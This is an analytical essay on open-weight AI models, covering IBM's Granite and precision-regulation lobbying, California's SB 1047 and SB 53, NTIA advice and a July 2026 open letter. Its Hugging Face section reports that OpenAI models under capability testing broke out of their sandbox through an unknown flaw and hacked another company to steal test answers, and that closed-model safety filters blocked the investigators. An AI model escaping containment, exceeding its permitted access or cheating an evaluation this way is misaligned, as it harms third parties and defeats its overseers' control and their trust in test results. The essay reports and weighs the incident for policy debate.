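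Filtering has worked less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the increase between the two models. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want, whereas specialized biological knowledge is easier to leave out.

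### The Hugging Face incident

Defenders of open models gained their best example so far in July 2026. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company turned to the model during a cyberattack because the safeguards on American ones got in its way. Hugging Face, a member of the AI Alliance, had published its own account four days earlier.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models, detected the intrusion. The security team then tried to use closed models to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked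 the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

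OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open-source models. It did not mention the blocked requests, so Hugging Face's account is the only source for them.

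The incident is evidence that defenders gain something from open models. Hugging Face could keep working without a supplier's permission and keep sensitive data in-house. But it is a single case, and GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack after other systems had detected it. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safeguards on closed services. Closed developers can also fix part of the problem by exempting vetted defenders from these safeguards, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for this.

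The attack does not clearly support either side. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the harm, because the developer had reduced the safeguards. OpenAI later reported that its agents had been misusing the same software since May and had caused an outage in early July. This supports Raghavan's distrust of leaving safety to a few companies. But OpenAI could shut down the more powerful of the models, an unreleased prototype, and restrict access to it. If the weights had been public, anyone could have kept running it with the safeguards off.

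### The Open Secure AI Alliance

IBM and Red Hat were among the first members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and more than 100 other organizations launched that month. It aims to find and fix software vulnerabilities with open models and tools. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon joined, though they had stayed out of the AI Alliance in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not listed as inaugural partners.

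Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the Hugging Face incident as proof that defenders need open models. It also acknowledges that people can remove guardrails from open models and use them for attacks. Nvidia responds that closed systems carry risks too, and that the remedy is strong safeguards, testing and rules against misuse. This response is fair but incomplete, because it does not explain how safeguards would constrain someone who has already downloaded the weights. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since companies that run their own models need chips.

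IBM's contribution is Lightwell, a commercial service that supplies repaired and digitally signed versions of open-source software. IBM (2026) launched it on 8 July with a catalogue of more than 6,500 components. Lightwell could make a lot of software safer, but it does not depend on open AI models. Catenaa reports that OpenAI's technology will help review and repair the code, so IBM's security business uses closed models alongside open ones, as Nvidia recommends.

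### From small models to the frontier

IBM's experience comes from releasing small models, and even the largest Granite 4.2 model fails most of the harder software tasks. A model at that level is unlikely to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, whether its weights are open or closed. Even a perfect safety record for Granite would therefore be weak evidence that a company can safely release a model close to the best in the world.

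Some of this record also applies to larger models. Outsiders can test a large open model just as Young tested small ones, although they need more hardware, and Granite Guardian can screen the prompts and responses of a model of any size. These benefits help people who want to use a model responsibly. But the danger from people who want to misuse a model grows with its abilities, and the Granite releases have never been a serious test of that danger.

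Other developers are already testing open development in practice by releasing capable open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills such as hacking. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the true frontier than these figures suggest.

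A short gap between open and closed models supports Raghavan's case about power, because customers who leave a closed supplier give up only a few months of progress. It also lets dangerous abilities spread quickly. If the cybersecurity gap holds, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best public models of July 2026. Defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have unrestricted access to the same abilities.

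## What rules does IBM want for open models, and whose interests do they serve?

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, governments have to decide whether to restrict their release. IBM argues that governments should regulate how people use models, open or closed, and not require permission to publish them.

### Precision regulation

IBM launched its campaign for "precision regulation" in January 2020, just before a panel on AI at Davos. Fortune (2020) reported that the company hoped for rules stricter than industry might write for itself but looser than governments might impose on their own.

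IBM explained its position on AI rules most clearly in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023), given at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. People can use the same wrench on a desk or an aeroplane, and the safety rules depend on which they are building.

Suppose a restaurant downloads Granite to recommend dishes, and a bank downloads it to help decide who gets a loan. Under precision regulation, the restaurant might only have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The bank would have to assess the system's likely effects, test it for bias and keep monitoring it. Under a licensing system, IBM might need a regulator's approval before either could download the model. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing the most capable models.

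IBM (2023) gives more detail in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper that divides responsibility between a system's "providers" and its "owners", who put it to use. Together, the paper and Montgomery's testimony show which duties IBM accepts:

| Subject | What IBM accepts | What IBM opposes or wants to limit |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Impact assessments, bias tests and continued monitoring | Equally heavy rules for low-risk uses |
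| Disclosure | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and publishing technical information about models and their training data | Having to reveal source code or trade secrets |
| Management | An official responsible for AI ethics, and an ethics board or similar body | New AI-specific testing rules where agreed standards would do |
| Liability | Holding those who cause harm to account | Full liability for companies that certify they follow recognized standards |
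| Development | Rules for particular applications | Regulating the technology itself, or pausing development for six months |

Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab applied this approach to open models in "Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI", a post published on the day the AI Alliance launched. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes the post's recommendations at length. Futurum discloses that it works or has worked for companies named in its article. In the post, New rejected licensing because it would constrain open development and reduce competition, and he thought it could even harm safety. He also wanted government bodies such as the US and UK AI safety institutes to favour openly developed standards, prioritise open access to safety research, and share technical resources.

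Precision regulation suits the harms that Montgomery discussed, such as unfair decisions about credit, housing and jobs. A bank, for example, is easy to find, answers to a regulator and can be held liable in court. A criminal who downloads a model to write malware is already breaking the law and will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Rules about use can punish that person afterwards, if the police find them, but only a rule about release can stop them from getting the weights. IBM's proposal therefore does little about the misuse that most worries critics of open weights.

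### What IBM and the Alliance told Washington

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about the risks and benefits of powerful models with downloadable weights. It received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes separate responses from IBM and the AI Alliance. IBM asked the government to preserve open development for the sake of safety, national competitiveness and wider access to the technology. The Alliance put more weight on evidence, calling for independent research on how to measure marginal risk and for regulators to balance that risk against the benefits.

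The inquiry ended well for both. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict the weights "at this time", but to collect evidence and be ready to act on specific risks. The AI Alliance welcomed the report in a statement that named Granite first among its examples of useful open models. However, the advice was based on the models of 2024, so it is of little help in judging whether the much stronger ones of late 2026 are safe to release.

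### California's SB 1047

A California bill, SB 1047, came closer to restricting open models. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described while amending it in mid-2024 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations, about ten times the computing power behind any model of the time. Developers would have to assess the risks, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. From 2028 they would also need outside audits.

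Granite was far below these limits. IBM put the cost of the final pre-training run for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $2 million, a fiftieth of the cost threshold. The bill mattered more to companies that might release very large models, such as Meta, and to everyone who hoped to build on those models.

Open-source developers objected first to a requirement that they be able to shut down a model, which they cannot do to copies on other people's computers. The committee's amendments largely resolved this by exempting modified copies outside the developer's control.

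Under the bill, a developer remained responsible for a modified version of its model unless someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a new model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could meet this duty. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behavior, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens. By those numbers, a stranger could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as it was originally trained on, and the developer would still be responsible for the result. This is a strong objection to the bill, but it is also a reason to worry about open weights, since a developer cannot promise that a safeguard will last if so little training can change it.

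The AI Alliance said it had raised concerns about the bill in May 2024, and it later supported a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary ones. The committee's list of registered opponents includes the California Chamber of Commerce but neither IBM nor the Alliance. The Chamber complained, as IBM might have, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

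None of this shows what IBM or Raghavan thought of SB 1047. In a 2025 submission to the US government, the AI Alliance said its comments were not meant to reflect the views of any particular member.

Supporters of the bill thought its demands were modest. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom the amended version was probably feasible for companies like itself, "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse". It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning: "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The Assembly committee's analysis warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if legislators waited for concrete harm.

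Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, an objection close to IBM's principle. But he still wanted to regulate the most powerful models, and he convened a group of experts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill that followed. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before releasing weights.

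The AI Alliance made the same objection when it opposed New York's RAISE Act, criticizing the use of computing power as a trigger for regulation and developers' liability for later uses they cannot control.

### The open letter of July 2026

By July 2026 the argument had shifted to Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on 16 July. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and compared such distillation to theft, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

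On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including IBM, published an open letter against a crackdown. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with an economic case. It argues that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training their own, and that competition among model developers, chip makers and cloud services lowers prices. Customers who change suppliers can also keep their data and what they have learned. The letter recommends saving the largest models for the hardest problems and using "efficient, specialized models everywhere else", which is nearly what Raghavan had been telling IBM's customers.

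The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models. They add that thieves can steal closed models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

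The letter's signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluations, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first two requests are easy to support. On the third, the signatories never say what a model would have to be able to do before restricting it was no longer premature. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product the maker can recall, but if an open-weight model proves harmful after release, its developer cannot withdraw it.

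The letter distinguishes distillation as a "widely used technique" for improving and testing models from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed ones, which it says targeted laws and contracts should address. The distinction is fair, but the letter leaves open which side Kimi K3 falls on. IBM signed the letter even though Raghavan explained that it trained Granite directly, partly for safety and data lineage. This is slightly awkward but consistent, since a company can avoid a method and still want it to be legal. IBM also has a practical reason to defend distillation, because it uses examples written by other developers' models.

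OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. The number of signatories then grew quickly. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, but not Anthropic.

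OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because each already published some open-weight models and the letter contains no call for anyone to release their best one. The long list of signatories therefore shows broad opposition to a ban but not much agreement about how open the strongest models should be.

Lichtenberg reported that Washington was also debating a narrower step, restricting Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Such a rule would depend on a model's country of origin, whereas IBM's approach depends on how risky the task is. The restriction could rule out a Chinese model used only to format documents, however carefully the user had tested it. IBM could still benefit, because it is one of the American companies with an open model to sell services around.

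### Who gains from open models?

Fortune reported on the day the Alliance launched that both sides were lobbying for rules that would favour them. IBM has an interest in rules that favour open models because it gives Granite away and earns most of its money elsewhere. For 2024, the year of the NTIA inquiry and SB 1047, IBM reported revenue of $62.8 billion, about three-quarters of it from software ($27.1 billion) and consulting ($20.7 billion).

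A hypothetical client with $1 million for an AI project might pay $400,000 of it to the developer of a closed model. If the client instead used a free model and spent $100,000 on computing to run it, it would have another $300,000 for connecting the model to its databases, training staff or starting a second project, all of which IBM sells help with. IBM also benefits if models are interchangeable, because no single developer can then raise its prices and take most of the client's budget. Red Hat's software runs on both a company's own machines and rented ones, so it is worth more to a client that can move its models between them.

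Precision regulation could also create customers for IBM. The World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone of technology* (2024) recommends governance software to help companies comply with changing rules, and gives IBM's watsonx.gov as its example. If the law puts most duties on the businesses that use AI, more of them will need such software.

IBM has followed this strategy before. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who led the company's Linux initiative, compares the debate over open AI with IBM's embrace of Linux, a free operating system, in the 2000s. He also quotes researchers who warn that companies use openness as "a rhetorical wand to lobby to entrench and bolster their positions".

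Closed developers also have an interest in the rules, since they would lose fewer customers if governments restricted free competitors. The Next Web argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each stood to gain from a block on Chinese open models, yet two of the three signed the letter within days. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024), which put it on the same side as the AI Alliance. Self-interest could explain this too, since the bill would have applied to OpenAI's own models. But if self-interest can explain whichever side a company takes, it doesn't help much in deciding which side is right.

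A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, especially those that only the company has the data to support, such as IBM's figure of up to 90% lower costs. It is also a reason to look for omissions. IBM says much more about banks and employers than about anonymous criminals. But neither IBM's profits nor Anthropic's determine whether open models are safe. Anyone can test whether a small model handles a task well or whether a few examples undo a safeguard.

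### Meta's changing release policy

A company's interests matter more for predicting whether it will stay open. Meta, the Alliance's other founder, is the best test of this. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, including the largest, 405-billion-parameter version. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced.

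In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a lightweight model that runs on a personal computer, under what it called a "permissive" open-source licence. It promised developers separate access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In an essay published with the release, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. He also defended distillation more broadly than the July letter had, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

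Zuckerberg praised openness as strongly as ever, but the open licence now came with the smaller model. There may be good safety reasons for that, and a permissive licence is better than Llama 2's restrictive one. Still, a business that was counting on getting Meta's best weights for free would have had to change its plans.

IBM has less reason to make the same change, because it doesn't depend on selling access to a leading model. The Apache 2.0 licence on its models lets users keep and modify the versions they already have, but it doesn't require IBM to publish the next version or to document it as well as the last.
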